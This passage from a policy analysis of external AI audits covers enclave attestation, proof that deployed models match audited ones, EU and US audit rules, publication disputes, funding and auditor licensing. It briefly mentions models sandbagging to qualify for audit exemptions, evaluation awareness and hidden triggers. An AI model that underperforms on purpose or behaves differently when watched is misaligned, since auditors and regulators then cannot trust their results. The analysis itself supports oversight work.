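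A measurement also identifies software without showing that it is safe. As *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out, attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. If the source code is closed, outsiders can only confirm that they are running the same unknown program as before. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a security assessment of the same family of Google machines used in the pilot, found that the basic protections worked as intended. But it also found firmware that the enclave measures but whose source code isn't available, and vendor-run services that users have to trust.

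Trask and colleagues note that every user of a given chip gets the same lowest-level firmware, so a cloud company can't quietly give one auditor a special version. That makes a targeted attack harder, but a mistake in the firmware would affect every user of that chip.

### Large models and reviewed code

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. A year later, the GLM-5.1 test used eight GPUs, but they were all in one server. *vLLM-Lens* reports inspecting GLM-5 across five machines in under six minutes without enclaves, so the inspection software isn't the main obstacle.

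With several servers, the auditor needs an attestation from each, and the servers need to exchange keys and encrypt the activations they send each other. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists attestation, key management, secure connections and GPU memory protection as areas that need more work. Trask and colleagues also name clusters as their next step. Until someone demonstrates this on a cluster, auditors may be unable to inspect the largest closed models, or may have to use copies with rounded weights.

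Not every AI chip supports enclaves either. Google's own AI chips did not as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. So Google would have to move a model from those chips to Nvidia's for an enclave audit, as it may have done for the pilot. The move could change activations slightly, because chips round numbers differently.

Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the time people need for legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware. This bottleneck will probably get worse as auditors get more access to internals. A benchmark program sends prompts and collects answers, but an interpretability experiment changes as the auditor learns more. If every change needs approval, she can't follow up an odd result the same afternoon, the way she could in a secure room. The reviewers also learn something about what she suspects.

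### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

Attestation can show that particular weights were in the enclave, but the developer chooses which weights to load. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial reason to use one version for tests and another for customers, since changes that make a model safer in an audit may make it less useful. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The identifier helps only if the developer can't attach it to different weights.

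Schnabl and colleagues propose a stronger check, in which the audit publishes a signed record containing the model's hash. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that its loaded model matches that hash before answering, then signs a record that links the model, audit score, prompt and answer. A customer or regulator can then detect whether the audited model has been replaced.

This requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves, not just use one for the audit. It would also need a new audit, or at least a new record, after every update. A different system prompt, filter or set of tools can change a product's behaviour without changing the weights, so the signed record should cover those as well as the hash of the weights.

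Rounding creates a similar difficulty. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave can certify that a rounded copy came from the full model, but that doesn't show the two behave alike. Their rounded model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. They attribute the difference to the rounding and to a shorter limit on text length. An auditor who tested only the copy would underestimate the model's knowledge and might miss a behaviour that the rounding had weakened.

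Even perfect proof that the weights match would not prevent evaluation awareness.

### Whether enclaves spread control

With an enclave, the developer can no longer read the auditor's tests or change a result without leaving evidence, but it can still refuse the audit. In the pilot's design, the enclave host's only special privilege is to switch it off. If the developer is the host, it can end an inspection that is going badly, although the auditor would know.

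Some of the developer's power also moves to the companies that supply the hardware. They hold the keys that every attestation depends on, and few companies make suitable chips. In a Google Cloud enclave like the pilot's, the chips come from Intel and Nvidia, so according to Trask and colleagues, Google would need help to forge a report. Amazon's enclave gives less separation because Amazon both designs the security hardware and runs the cloud. If Google's own chips come to support enclaves, one company could own the model, design the chip, host the machine and verify the report. An auditor of Gemini would then be better off with an enclave on another company's hardware.

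Repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves makes a false result harder to produce, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, but it gives thieves more places to attack. Suppose each of k platforms has an independent chance q of being compromised. The chance that all of them are compromised, so that an attacker could make every result agree, is q^k, while the chance of a leak from at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k

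Suppose an audit is repeated on three platforms, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised (an invented figure). The chance that all three are compromised, which could let a false result go undetected, is about 0.01%. The chance that at least one is compromised, which could be enough to leak the weights, is 14%. The developer will therefore want fewer platforms, because a leak would hurt it most, and the auditor will want more, because a false result would hurt it most. A sensible compromise is to run the full audit on one platform and repeat a few key tests on a second, using prompts whose exposure would do the auditor little harm, although the weights would still have to go to both.

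*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open software framework, tested on Llama-3 8B, for running models privately on commercially available enclaves. If auditors can move the software between clouds, no single cloud company can hold up their work, though they would still rely on the chipmakers.

Two other proposals would change the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes purpose-built devices that could run private tests at regular points during training and reveal only the results. Both parties would have to trust whoever designed and built the devices. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that aims to avoid chips both parties must trust. The system would record network traffic, then repeat a random sample of the recorded work on separate machines that aren't connected to any network. Each party would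 rely only on small, simple devices for the most sensitive tasks, such as comparing results. This would spread control more widely than enclaves do, but the system is still a plan, and it is designed to verify computation rather than to inspect internals.

Auditors also have little influence over what chip makers build. elsiejang1 reports that Nvidia began researching GPU enclaves because one customer asked for them. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies want to protect their data, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to keep improving the encryption. Publishing firmware source code matters more to auditors who can't take the manufacturer's word, but they buy very few chips. ANSSI says providers should let users attest the entire trusted base and cooperate on open protocols. Governments could require both when they buy enclave hardware for their AI institutes.

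## Who grants access, who pays and who may publish

An enclave can protect both parties' secrets, but it takes a contract or a law to oblige a developer to accept an audit. Contracts and laws also settle who picks the inspector, sets the questions, supplies the compute and approves the report. In a voluntary arrangement, the developer can veto nearly all of these decisions. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, worked on OpenAI's terms and could not have forced it to grant access if it had refused.

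### European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply. The rules differ for a developer's own testers, outside evaluators and the regulator.

Appendix 3.4 of the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers any team that evaluates a model. Developers who sign the code must give the team adequate access, including activations, gradients, logits and the chain of thought "as appropriate". They must also provide enough compute, engineering help and time, for example 20 business days for most evaluations. Under the words "as appropriate", the developer first decides what access to give and can take security risks into account, so a team that asks for activations has a good argument but no automatic right to them.

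Appendix 3.5 requires the same standard of access for independent external evaluators, whom the developer chooses. The developer can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. This protection relies on the developer's compliance, whereas an enclave would protect the test prompts with encryption.

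Developers can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on leading tests of general and dangerous abilities. A model that sandbags could meet that condition. The code tells developers to test in ways that reduce sandbagging, but no outsider would check whether they had succeeded.

The regulator has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may demand, including the weights, the machines that host the model, everything the developer's employees can reach, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during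 interaction with the model". The last item seems to cover reading and writing activations, although the article doesn't use that word.

The Commission's decision sets the deadline and can specify how fast the developer's system must respond. The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging so the developer can't see which tests the Commission runs. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. The developer may object to an expert, giving reasons, but doesn't choose one. A developer that refuses access faces fines. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, it can keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

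EU law can therefore compel white-box access under Article 92, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a university group can't use it to inspect a model. The Commission also needs staff who know how to inspect a model's weights. When the code came out in 2025, the people who led its drafting urged the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 staff and to pay technical experts much more than usual.

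### American rules

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, but it doesn't guarantee the auditor white-box access to their models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. An auditor could do much of this from documents and interviews. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes the auditor as having "reasonably necessary" access. An auditor and a developer could disagree about whether checking a particular safety claim requires access to activations.

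In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York required independent audits. That may no longer be true of California, which Goyal and colleagues listed in November among places with recent laws on audits and related assessments.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would create two levels of scrutiny. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

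According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the licensed verifier would have access to unredacted "materials, records, and assessments" at any time. That is a strong right to documents, but the phrase leaves open whether the verifier could run a probe or compute a gradient. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier than that.

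The bill hadn't become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

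| Rule | Who picks the inspector | Access to internals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, external evaluation | the developer | activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" | voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | the Commission | the Commission can demand weights and the ability to read and change the model's state | in force |
| Illinois audit | the developer | "reasonably necessary" access, with no guarantee of white-box access | law, with audits from 2028 |
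| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | the developer | checks compliance with the developer's framework | bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | the developer, from a licensed list | unredacted materials, with no explicit mention of activations in the sponsor's summary of access | bill |

In September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

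### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

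Anthropic replied that the claim didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

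Reuters' sources were anonymous and the talks changed within days, so their account doesn't show what is in the final contracts. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wants to approve some reports. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, may be affected, although Anthropic didn't say whether it counts Faculty as new. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

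The right to approve a report gives a company more control than the right to redact it. Readers of a redacted report can see that a passage is missing and ask why, but they may never learn that a blocked report existed. Redaction can still hide important information, since Reuters reports that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's rule lets evaluators reveal that the company made major redactions, but someone still has to decide which ones are major.

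Evaluators may also hold back without any order from the company. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Better publication terms would only partly help, because an evaluator who depends on invitations still has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. A legal duty to accept evaluators would reduce that pressure.

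More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Current and proposed laws meet only some of these demands. Illinois developers will have to publish a "high-level summary" of each audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such a summary might not show what the auditor tested. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set standards for how companies justify redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. This seems a sensible minimum for audits of dangerous abilities, because someone outside the company could check whether the redactions hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

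Employees can also report problems that an evaluator misses or can't publish. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and gives covered employees access to a state hotline. Protection for the developer's employees may not extend to an embedded evaluator, who works for another organisation.

### Who pays the inspector

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. It has the money, and an audit costs little compared with training a large model. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. The Illinois bill said the fee couldn't depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Neither rule removes the incentive, because an unhappy developer can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues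 want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

An evaluator may also have other business with the company it evaluates. Accenture, which owns Faculty, promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses under a separate arrangement, so a critical report from Faculty could make it harder for another part of Accenture to sell Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release about the embedded evaluation addressed this possible conflict.

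Philanthropic funding avoids direct payment by the developer, but an evaluator can still depend on a company without receiving a fee. METR says that it doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does receive free use of their models. This free use was worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation alone. To its credit, METR has disclosed that its free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of the people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Donors also choose which subjects to support and can stop giving.

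A levy would make developers fund audits without letting them choose the auditors. Each developer would pay a set share of its revenue or spending into a fund, and a public body would choose and pay the auditors. At an illustrative rate of 0.1% of AI development spending, a developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold of $10 billion over three years would pay $10 million, or about $3.3 million a year. The annual payment is about four times the cost of keeping a model the size of GLM-5 loaded all year at Amazon's prices. Developers would probably lobby over the rate and who runs the fund, but they couldn't punish an individual auditor by withholding the next contract.

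Public funding from general taxes works similarly, except that the inspectors depend on the government's budget and priorities. A government may also be reluctant to embarrass a company whose investment it wants. It also has to compete for staff, although the UK's institute has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay and recruiting faster.

A levy combined with public selection of the auditor looks like the best choice for compulsory audits. Philanthropy is better suited to exploratory research that no regulator has ordered. Neither would be enough for closed models without a duty to grant access.

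### A few inspectors or many

The type of fault partly determines whether a few embedded evaluators would do better than many outside auditors with less access. Suppose one embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault, and each of ten outside teams has a 10% chance using only an API. If the outside teams' chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if they use similar tests, they'll tend to miss the same things. Ten more teams may also add little when a fault leaves no sign in the model's replies unless someone happens to find the trigger.

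Having many inspectors also makes findings harder to suppress, because a second team can repeat a disputed test. The main argument against giving every team deep access is the risk of leaks. A reasonable compromise would let a few teams read and change activations anywhere in the model, while a larger group gets probe scores, token probabilities and use of a fine-tuning service. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent for giving many researchers a legal right of access. It already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency.

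AVERI, the auditing institute behind Brundage and colleagues' proposal, suggests four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an inspection justifies. At AAL-1, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all advanced AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole. AVERI wants the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

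These levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which list what an evaluator can see. An auditor could receive every activation and still provide low assurance if she couldn't confirm which model produced them. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Expiry would be especially useful for findings based on probes, since a probe trained on one version of a model may fail on the next.

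### Legal safe harbours

Outsiders who test a model without the developer's permission may face legal claims that they infringed copyright, broke a contract or got around the controls that hide parts of a system, according to NTIA. Several respondents to its consultation asked for a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from such claims if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one for good-faith research and auditing, limited to people who follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody would be responsible for harm the research caused.

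A safe harbour would help most with research through an ordinary API. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they recovered the last table of weights from two GPT-3 models. Under a safe harbour, another team could attempt something similar without permission and with less fear of a lawsuit. But a safe harbour doesn't require developers to return activations, so for inspecting the internals of closed models it can only supplement a right of access.

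### Accreditation and the new gatekeepers

Accreditation would show regulators and the public which auditors are competent, and make developers more willing to let them in. But Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and strict rules could reduce that number considerably. Requirements for independence and expertise also conflict, since the people who know most about closed models have usually worked for or with the companies that make them. When the Commission appoints an expert under the EU regulation, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The Commission would have to take those agreements into account, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude the four organisations.

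The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department considerable power over who can inspect the largest developers. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their methods for approval and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be thorough, but it may discourage small groups from applying. If only three firms had licences and they had equal numbers of clients, the loss of one licence would leave the other two with 50% more work each.

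Fathom expects competition between licensed verifiers to improve their methods. But *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could keep new AI companies out of the market. It says the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the assessor market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. The newsletter also reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, prefers mandatory government review, which would replace several private gatekeepers with a single public one.

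There is a real danger that licensing will create a new small group of auditors, because newcomers would struggle to match incumbents that had both a licence and deep access to closed models. The incumbents would learn from systems that nobody else could study, and that experience would help them renew their licences. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates, endorsements for particular specialities and joint work by several organisations, so a university group that is good at probes could carry out one part of an audit without qualifying for all of it. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed US companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from the new profession, so they shouldn't be the only ones to set the rules for entering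 it.

Accreditation would do least harm if it were required only for the deepest access. Researchers without a licence could then use shallower access to challenge accredited auditors' findings. A licensing body could also require each accredited auditor to let another team repeat some of its tests, and rotate auditors so that no firm inspects the same developer indefinitely.
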